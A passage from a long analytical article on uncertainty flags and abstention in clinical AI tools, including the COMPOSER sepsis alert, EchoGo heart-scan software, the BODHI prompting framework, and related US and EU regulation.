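Another problem is that the study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors ordered a blood culture and gave at least four days of antibiotics. If the alert led doctors to do this for milder cases, mortality among the counted patients would fall even if the alert saved no one. The number of sepsis patients did rise, from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day. If the roughly 110 extra patients had all been mild cases who survived, mortality among the others would have been 10.5%, about the same as before the alert. However, patients' organ damage at the onset of sepsis was similar in both periods, which is evidence against this explanation.

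Patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify a doctor. For an 80-year-old man with typical illnesses, the estimated time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours, compared with 14.5 hours when the nurse suspected no infection. The alert may have sped up treatment, but nurses were probably also more likely to call a doctor about obviously infected patients, whom doctors would have treated sooner anyway.

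Even if the alert saved lives, the study cannot show that abstention contributed. The hospitals introduced the risk score, the pop-up, the staff training and the abstentions together, and no group of patients had the alert without the abstentions. Abstaining may have helped by removing false alarms, so that nurses took the remaining alerts more seriously, but it may also have withheld useful warnings about some patients.

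Nurses saw an alert only when a score was above the threshold, so an indeterminate patient looked the same as a low-risk one to anyone relying on the alerts. This avoids the notice that may have misled clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, but the absence of an alert may still reassure staff. If 1.1% of the 1,152 sepsis patients were indeterminate throughout, as in the earlier tests, that would be about 13 patients.

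Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot draw firm conclusions about cause because their study was not randomised. They also did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

### What a better comparison would need

A stepped-wedge trial, in which wards start using a system at different times, is a stronger design than a before-and-after study because wards that have not yet started provide a comparison during the same season. Critical Care Reviews summarises a trial of this kind that tested sepsis screening on about 60,000 ward patients. Mortality was 3.2% with screening and 3.1% without it. A benefit appeared only after statistical adjustment, when the risk of death was 15% lower with screening (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

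The University of Maryland Medical System is planning a randomised stepped-wedge trial of two risk scores, one for sepsis, with about 150,000 patients, according to FindATrial's *UMMS SEPSys sepsis prediction and RESCUE deterioration risk scoring for adult inpatients*. The trial could show whether such alerts help, but isolating the effect of abstention would require comparing two versions of the same alert, one that abstains and one that always gives a score.

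Such a trial would need many patients to show an effect on deaths. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 11.4% to 9.5% would require about 4,100 sepsis patients in each group. The two San Diego departments would take nearly three years to treat that many, and abstention alone probably has a smaller effect than the whole alert. Researchers could study false alerts and nurses' responses much sooner, but these are only indirect evidence of benefit. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a systematic review that includes COMPOSER, stresses that good prediction does not automatically help patients, because the benefit also depends on who receives an alert and what they do next.

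### A language model for middling scores

A newer version, COMPOSER-LLM, keeps the test for unfamiliar patients and adds a second check for scores between 0.5 and 0.75 (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*). Scores above 0.75 trigger an alert directly, and scores below 0.5 trigger none. The researchers call the middle range "high uncertainty" because alerts there are often false. This label is based on how close a score is to the threshold, not on how much the model has learned about similar patients.

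For these patients, an open language model called Mixtral searches the doctors' notes and scan reports for signs such as fever, low blood pressure or a history of blood clots. A separate calculator then ranks 19 conditions, including severe sepsis and illnesses that resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(disease | signs) = P(disease) × P(signs | disease) / P(signs).

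The calculator treats the signs as independent within each disease and multiplies their probabilities. In an invented example, sepsis and heart failure are the only possible illnesses and are equally common. Fever occurs in 80% of sepsis patients and 10% of heart failure patients. Low blood pressure occurs in 50% of sepsis patients and 20% of heart failure patients. For a patient with both signs, the products are 0.40 for sepsis and 0.02 for heart failure, which gives a 95% probability of sepsis. An alert appears if severe sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the language model has found a suspected bacterial infection in the notes.

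Using the language model only to find signs worked better than asking it directly whether the patient had sepsis. On stored records, the full system detected 72% of sepsis patients, and 53% of its alerts were correct. Asking the model directly detected 34% of sepsis patients, and 35% of the alerts were correct.

The researchers then ran the system on live data from 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024.

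| | COMPOSER alone | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis patients detected | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Correct alerts | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per 100 patient-hours | 3.4 | 0.9 |

Nurses never saw the alerts in this silent test, so the results do not show whether the alerts would affect care. The evaluation also included only patients with at least one score above 0.5. This excluded anyone COMPOSER had marked indeterminate throughout, so the 70.8% does not count sepsis missed because COMPOSER abstained.

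The counting rule probably makes the system look better than it would in use. A sepsis patient counted as detected if severe sepsis was among the top five conditions, but a patient without sepsis counted as a false alarm only if severe sepsis ranked first. In use, the system would alert for any patient with a suspected infection and severe sepsis in the top five. The published figures imply about 98 correct alerts and 71 false ones. If 70 more patients without sepsis had met that alert rule, only 41% of alerts would have been correct.

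Some of the false alarms were useful. Two physicians, both on the research team, reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time.

COMPOSER-LLM replaced the original in live use in August 2024. The conference abstract *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) reports that the share of alerts to which staff replied "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%. Time to antibiotics did not change significantly.

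The number of dismissed alerts may have risen even though their share of all alerts fell. The abstract reports 2,539 alerts in the 20 months before the change and 1,978 in the eight months after, an increase from about 127 to 247 a month. If both figures include every alert, dismissed alerts rose from roughly 35 to 50 a month. Part of the increase might be because the new system can alert at scores as low as 0.5, whereas the old threshold was 0.6.

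A randomised trial at the same hospitals overlapped with this comparison. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) reports that, from December 2024, some of the departments' 66 doctors received feedback from a language model on whether they had followed the national standard for sepsis care. Compliance was 82.9% with feedback and 70.1% without it, but deaths did not differ significantly. The trial did not test COMPOSER, but the feedback could have changed how quickly doctors gave antibiotics in the last months of the COMPOSER-LLM comparison. The trial also shows that these departments can run randomised trials of software.

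Three people who worked on COMPOSER have a financial interest in this kind of technology. UC San Diego Health's *Study* (2026), a press release about the feedback trial, discloses that they co-founded and hold equity in Clairyon, a digital health company. Few hospitals could develop a similar system themselves, because building COMPOSER took more than $10 million in public grants over five years, according to *COMPOSER-LLM*, a blog post by its developers.

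### A heart scan with no diagnosis

EchoGo Heart Failure looks for heart failure with preserved ejection fraction, in which the heart pumps out a normal share of its blood but the pressure inside it is too high. The software analyses one ultrasound video and returns a positive, negative or "nondiagnostic" result. The manufacturer's product page, Ultromics' *EchoGo Heart Failure*, lists Northwestern University and the University of Wisconsin among the software's users.

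*Automated Echocardiographic Detection of Heart Failure With Preserved Ejection Fraction* (Akerman, Porumb and colleagues, 2023) describes how the software abstains. The software divides the video into overlapping sequences of 30 frames, calculates a probability of disease for each, and gives a nondiagnostic result if the average entropy of these probabilities is above 0.59. This average uses the formula for aleatoric uncertainty, but over pieces of one video instead of several models. If the software uses natural logarithms and every sequence has the same probability, the result is nondiagnostic when that probability is between about 28% and 72%. The rule therefore mostly flags probabilities in the middle of the range, and an unfamiliar heart will still get a diagnosis if its probabilities are all near 0 or all near 1.

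In a test on 1,284 patients from the Mayo Clinic's regional hospitals, 94 results (7.3%) were nondiagnostic. Among the rest, the software detected 87.8% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 81.9% of those without it. Abstaining seems to improve the results only slightly. Innolitics describes regulatory tests of a later version in which 116 of 1,578 results (7.4%) were nondiagnostic, and leaving them out raised the AUROC from 0.937 to 0.947.

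Readers can also use the Mayo figures to check whether the software abstained more often for groups with little training data. The error rates in the table exclude nondiagnostic results.

| Group | Share of development data | Nondiagnostic | Disease missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.5% | 6.0% | 17% | 7% |
| White, non-Hispanic | 89.7% | 7.9% | 13% | 25% |
| Other | 1.6% | 6.8% | 5% | 10% |

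The software abstained slightly less often for the two rare groups. This may not be a failure, because it made fewer errors overall for them than for white patients. But it missed the disease more often in Black patients than in white patients, though the difference could be due to chance. The abstention rate did not show how little data the software had learned from.

Whether the software gives a nondiagnostic result also depends on which video it receives. Akerman and colleagues had two videos for each of 82 patients. The first video was nondiagnostic for 12 patients, and the second produced a diagnosis for seven of them. A clinic could therefore get fewer nondiagnostic results by trying another video, but the diagnoses it gains may be less reliable because these patients are probably borderline cases.

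More recent tests used pressure measurements from inside the heart, which are the standard for diagnosing this disease. Sachar, Latz and colleagues (2026), in *Invasive haemodynamic validation of an artificial intelligence echocardiographic tool*, studied 28 patients in Chicago. Doctors had measured each patient's heart pressure at rest and during exercise. Of the 20 patients who had the disease, the software gave 14 a negative result. It gave these definite answers instead of abstaining, so the safeguard missed most of the errors it needed to catch.

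One likely reason is that few patients in the training data had had such measurements, and none had had them during exercise. Mild disease that raises the pressure only during exercise may therefore have been consistently mislabeled "healthy" in training, or the resting video may show no sign of it. The sample was small and came from patients with unexplained breathlessness, so the miss rate may differ in other patients.

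In another small study, the software abstained much more often. In *Association of a Novel Echocardiographic Artificial Intelligence Model With Invasive Hemodynamics*, Hamid, Akerman and colleagues (2026) tested it on 29 patients who all had raised heart pressure during exercise. It gave 19 positive, three negative and seven uncertain results. The reported accuracy of 86% is 19 of the 22 patients who got a definite answer. The software identified 66% of all 29 patients. When the researchers repeated the scans a month after a procedure to lower the pressure, only three results were uncertain.

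### How much work abstention leaves for staff

A system that sometimes gives no diagnosis may still improve on the alternatives. Two standard scoring systems for the same heart disease, which combine several measurements, gave no clear answer for 55% and 60% of Akerman and colleagues' patients. But when one of them, HFA-PEFF, did give an answer, it was more accurate than EchoGo, detecting 95% of cases and correctly clearing 97% of patients without the disease. This may be partly because the researchers defined the disease using some of the same measurements. When EchoGo classified the patients whom HFA-PEFF had left undecided, it correctly cleared only 71% of those without the disease. Replacing an indeterminate score with an answer can spare a patient further tests, but a wrong answer can lead to unnecessary ones.

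Abstention is a bigger drawback when the software fails on scans that people can read. *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* tested software that measures how well the heart pumps. Each of 867 patients with suspected heart failure had one scan with a handheld device and one with a full-sized machine. The software produced a measurement for 77% of the full-sized machine's scans, the same share as human experts. For handheld scans, the figures were 61% for the software and 76% for the experts.

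Poor image quality probably caused many of the missing results, but it cannot fully explain those from handheld scans, because experts could measure more of these scans than the software could. A clinic that relied on the software with handheld devices would have no measurement for about 338 of the 867 patients. Experts could provide one for at least 130 of these patients, and the rest would need another scan or a different test.

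## What clinicians, ethicists and regulators ask for

COMPOSER and EchoGo sometimes give no answer, but doctors in a Belgian study complained that AI tools always give one. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 physicians, seven of whom had used AI in their work. The interviews were mainly about a planned tool to help decide which men need a prostate biopsy. "The software will never say that it doesn't know," one radiologist said. Other physicians also worried that AI gives a definite answer where a doctor would keep several possibilities open. They trusted AI least in unclear cases, although they thought it would be most useful there.

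The same team surveyed 51 men with localised prostate cancer at the University Hospital of Liège. About 71% agreed that AI can improve diagnosis, but only 45% wanted doctors to use it in their own care. Another 45% were unsure and 10% said no. Among the men who were unsure or unwilling, about half were highly concerned about losing human contact, and about half were highly concerned about who would be accountable for errors. The 16 patients in the follow-up interviews and focus groups consistently wanted a physician to be responsible.

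All the patients and most of the physicians came from one hospital, and they discussed a tool that did not yet exist. Fewer than half of the physicians the team invited at the hospital agreed to take part, so those with strong views on AI may be overrepresented.

In interviews for Health Education England's *Aspects of clinical reasoning and decision making (CRDM)*, clinicians in England raised the problem of judging when a model is reliable. They are used to judging how far to trust a laboratory test, because its error rate is fairly stable across broad groups of patients. A model's reliability depends on how the patient compares with its training data, which clinicians usually cannot see, and it can drop sharply for patients near the limits of that data. The model may also fail on cases that people find easy. Health Education England concludes that clinicians should decide for each patient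 how much to trust AI.

An uncertainty flag could supply some of the information these clinicians want, but they may not use it well. In the bottle-checking experiment, pharmacists who saw a histogram of the model's uncertainty ended up trusting the AI more than those who did not, but by a rough measure they were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

### The ethical case for flags

*Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don't know* (2021), a short article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, states the main argument for flags in its title. It starts from the view that the ethics of medical AI depends partly on knowledge. A doctor has to weigh a model's estimate against other evidence, and cannot do that responsibly without knowing how far to trust the estimate.

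*Artificial intelligence, ethics, and hospital medicine* explains that the accuracy of an AI system's answer depends on the quality of the data and on how similar the patient is to the people in it. Hospital doctors already consider the limits of the evidence behind other decisions, as part of their duty to help patients and avoid harming them. If they have the same duty when they use AI, someone has to tell them when a patient is unlike those in the data. The developer can usually judge this better than the doctor, who has never seen the training records.

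In *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues call for personalised measures of uncertainty and suggest conformal prediction as one way to produce them. However, Barber and colleagues proved that conformal prediction's guarantee cannot hold for each individual patient without further assumptions.

The idea of individual risk also has a more basic problem. A person belongs to countless groups, such as 60-year-old women, those who smoke, and those who smoke and have a cyst of a certain size. Each group can have a different rate of cancer, and the data don't determine which rate is the person's true risk. Barreñada and colleagues conclude that AI will always give estimates for groups, however narrowly the developers define them. A flag can still warn that the model has little evidence about similar patients, but which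 patients count as similar depends on the inputs the developers choose.

Besides uncertainty about a prediction, a doctor may need to know when a decision depends on something missing from the software's data, such as a patient's own experience of an illness. *Computer Says*, an editorial by Starke, Drogt and Jongsma in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, proposes a separate notice for such decisions. Disagreement among the members of an ensemble would not reveal this gap, because they all lack the same information. The editorial also warns that overly cautious output can mislead doctors when the evidence is strong.

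Most systems combine aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in a single score, which can also mislead doctors. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* warns that a heatmap based on such a score may lead them to mistake a gap in the training data for a medically complicated part of the scan.

### Patients' values and the choice of threshold

Many diagnostic programs calculate a probability but show only a recommendation, such as "refer for surgery" when the probability of cancer is above 10%. Choosing 10% involves judging whether a missed cancer or an unnecessary operation is worse, and patients may disagree about that. A developer who sets one threshold for everyone ignores this difference and hides from patients that there was a choice to make.

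Decision theory shows how the threshold depends on a patient's values. If missing a cancer is k times as bad as operating unnecessarily, surgery is the better choice when the probability of cancer is above

1 / (1 + k).

This affects uncertainty flags too. In the earlier example, five models put the risk that Patient C's ovarian tumour was cancerous at 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 18%. The table shows what those models would recommend for three patients with the same risk estimates but different values.

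| How much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary operation | Threshold for surgery | Models favouring surgery |
|---|---|---|
| 99 times | 1% | 5 of 5 |
| 9 times | 10% | 2 of 5 (a third is exactly at the threshold) |
| 3 times | 25% | 0 of 5 |

The models disagree about the risk by the same amount for all three patients, but the disagreement affects the decision only for the second. A flag with a fixed threshold would appear for all three or for none.

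One solution is to show the doctor the probability, or a range when the training data were sparse or unrepresentative, and let the doctor and patient decide together. Another is to ask patients about their values beforehand, much as financial advisers ask clients about risk, and have the software adjust its recommendation. The second approach is difficult because answers can depend on how the questions are worded, and many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis, the detection of disease that would never have harmed them. Some patients have no settled preference, so the software would still need a default. Either approach takes more of the doctor's time than a simple recommendation.

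### A proposal for software that pauses

In *Beyond overconfidence*, an international group led by researchers at MIT proposes BODHI ("Bridging, Open, Discerning, Humble, Inquiring"), a way to build systems that report their own uncertainty (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026). Their example is a fictional program that reads the chest X-ray of a 78-year-old. It outputs a 72% probability of fluid in the lungs, plus or minus 11 percentage points, with a note that its training data came mostly from younger patients. The paper is theoretical and includes no new data.

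MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* describes a system in which one module would make the model assess its own certainty, taking into account how complex the case is. If the model's confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, the system can pause and flag the mismatch. It can then request a specific test or part of the patient's history, or recommend a specialist.

Such a system would need to detect the mismatch reliably. A developer could easily catch the 78-year-old by comparing the patient's age with the ages in the training data, but someone has to think of that rule in advance. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested 24 general detectors on intensive care records, none did much better than chance when the unfamiliar patients differed only in age.

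In the published test of BODHI, Arslan and colleagues gave 200 written cases from the HealthBench Hard benchmark to GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, two small language models that OpenAI has since superseded. MIT Critical Data's *BODHI Framework*, the project's own page, describes the tested version as a "prompting implementation", meaning it changed the models' instructions and not the models themselves.

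| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Asked an appropriate clarifying question, without BODHI | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Asked an appropriate clarifying question, with BODHI | 97.3% | 73.5% |
| Change in overall quality score | +16.6 points | +2.2 points |

The increase in questions shows that the models followed instructions designed to make them ask. The extra questions did little to improve GPT-4o-mini's answers. MIT Critical Data suggests that a model should ask a question in nearly all of these cases. If so, the test cannot show whether a model would also ask when it already had enough information, the equivalent of a false alarm.

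The reported effect sizes also look more impressive than they are. GPT-4.1-mini's quality score improved by 16.6 points, with a Cohen's d of 11.56, compared with 0.53 for the cardiologists who received sets of diagnoses for complex cases. This implies a standard deviation of only 1.4 points. Scores for 200 different cases would almost certainly vary more than that, so the d of 11.56 probably reflects variation between the five repeated runs of the whole test. It therefore shows that the result was repeatable, and cannot be compared with the cardiologists' d.

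In March 2026 the group was working on adding BODHI to systems based on the MIMIC records and introducing it to clinicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health, a hospital network in Massachusetts. In July, Maximin Lange, a member of the group, said they had tested it only on written cases, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026). No one yet knows whether such a system would pause for the right patients, or whether doctors would make better decisions when it did.

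### Objections to flags and possible replies

Critics could argue that honest estimates of uncertainty would leave doctors unable to decide. If most patients have ranges as wide as those in the ovarian tumour study, a flag based on width will appear for most of them and will not help the doctor choose a treatment. Patients might find the uncertainty even harder to deal with. Riley and colleagues point out that a single risk figure is already hard to explain, and a range around it adds a second kind of uncertainty.

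Riley and colleagues do not recommend telling every patient about the uncertainty, but they think health professionals should know about it. A doctor can then decide what to pass on. The flag can also depend on whether the uncertainty would change the decision, which happens less often than a wide range of estimates. In the ovarian tumour study, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about treatment, so a quarter or more of the models can have disagreed with the majority for at most 44 of the 100 patients.

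A second objection is that a tool can be worth using even if its estimates for individuals are very uncertain. Barreñada and colleagues argue that evidence of benefit across a population is enough to justify decisions based on a model. Two models can be equally beneficial overall and still recommend different treatments for the same person. A doctor who ignores an uncertain recommendation has to rely on something else, and the doctor's own estimate may be worse. Suppose a model is right for 70 of 100 flagged patients and doctors working alone are right for 65. If the flag makes doctors disregard the model, it causes five extra errors.

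This is a good reason to test a flag before using it, but evidence from a population supports a tool only for the kinds of people in that population. PREVENT performed well across Asian and Pacific Islander groups overall but tended to overstate risk for Filipino patients. Researchers can also judge flags by the same standard as models, by comparing patients' outcomes when doctors use the tool with and without a flag. Barreñada and colleagues themselves want doctors to acknowledge the uncertainty when they discuss treatment with patients.

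Clinicians may also stop paying attention if flags appear too often. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites evidence of alert fatigue among doctors who repeatedly use software that marks possible lesions during endoscopy. It also describes a randomised study in which doctors assessed videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, before and after seeing an AI's advice. They disregarded correct advice in 16% of cases and changed 9% of their initially correct assessments to incorrect ones. These studies concern advice about disease, but there is little reason to expect doctors to be more patient with warnings about the software itself. COMPOSER would produce about three such warnings an hour in a 20-bed emergency department if it displayed every indeterminate result.

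Developers can raise the threshold to reduce the number of flags, but the system will then miss more errors. Abstaining silently, as COMPOSER does, avoids interrupting staff but leaves them unaware of the model's uncertainty. A compromise would be to interrupt clinicians only when they can act, such as by ordering a missing blood test, and to record the other flags in the chart without an alert.

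The last objection is that flags shift blame from the developer to the clinician. Dementia software often gives a doctor only a number. Kang, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Black-Box AI* that the doctor must still decide whether a 70% likelihood means starting treatment or ordering another scan. The doctor takes final responsibility and may have to defend the decision in court without understanding how the software reached its answer.

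A flag could make the doctor's position worse, because the record would show if they followed advice despite a warning and the patient came to harm, or if they rejected advice that was right. The developer has an incentive to flag generously, because it can cite each flag in its defence if something goes wrong. In *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice*, an interview study with family doctors and people who had experienced depression, participants thought that clinicians who know about a risk would feel personally liable for not acting quickly enough. The study adds that doctors have little guidance on managing the risks of using such models.

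However, clinicians are responsible for their decisions whether or not the software flags uncertainty, and they have less information without a flag. Lange argues that the software should be required to show its uncertainty, so that clinicians do not have to second-guess a tool that always presents its output as certain. A useful flag also needs to include a reason and a practical next step. *CURE-AI*, another proposal from 2026, gives the example of a diabetes program that pauses its treatment recommendation because 12 hours of glucose readings are missing, and prompts the clinician to upload them before choosing a dose. A hospital could also agree in advance how staff should respond to a flag, and require the developer to report how many flagged predictions turn out to be wrong, which would give the developer a reason not to flag too many patients.

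### What American rules require

In the United States, the rules depend on whether the software counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision support software in 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so programs that read mammograms or heart scans are devices.

Exempt software must also let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), this is meant to keep them from relying primarily on the software to diagnose or treat a patient. The requirement is a safeguard against automation bias, but it assumes that a clinician who can see the reasoning will notice when it doesn't fit the patient.

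The FDA issued its current final guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026, replacing the 2022 version, and revised it on 29 January, according to MedDeviceGuide. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but developers usually follow it. The agency expects exempt software to come with a plain-language explanation of its data sources, validation and limitations, according to the National Law Review. It also expects the output to include patient-specific information so that the clinician can review the recommendation.

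A statement of limitations is a general warning. The developer of a heart-risk calculator could meet this expectation by writing that the sample included few Filipino patients, but a doctor would have to read that, remember it and apply it to the right patient months later. A flag would appear when the doctor entered the patient's details, and could also respond to unusual combinations of measurements that no list of limitations includes. Patient-specific information is closer to a flag, but a developer could meet that expectation by showing which test results led to a recommendation, without estimating how reliable the model is for that patient.

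The FDA's 2026 guidance may leave more software for time-critical decisions unregulated. The agency removed most of the language that automatically classified such software as a device, but the National Law Review notes that at least one such passage remains. It is therefore unclear whether tools that warn of emergencies count as devices, and these are the tools whose reasoning clinicians have the least time to review.

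For AI that does count as a device, the FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on how developers should address transparency and bias, among other things. In April 2026 Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, said it still planned to issue a final version, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA has put the final version on its "B-list" of lower-priority planned documents. Developers are supposed to train their models on data that reflect the device's intended patients. This should reduce the number of patients who differ from those in the training data, but it does not help a doctor identify the ones who remain.

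### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside assessor, as most diagnostic software does. Article 13 requires the developer to supply instructions that state the expected accuracy, known circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. These are general warnings, like the FDA's statement of limitations.

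Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet bind the makers of medical devices. The Act set 2 August 2027 as the start date for such devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it.

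Neither article requires software to estimate its uncertainty about each patient. A flag could support the oversight that Article 14 describes by giving a doctor a reason to override a recommendation for a particular patient. But the article requires only measures that are appropriate and proportionate, so a manufacturer could argue that clear instructions and staff training are enough.
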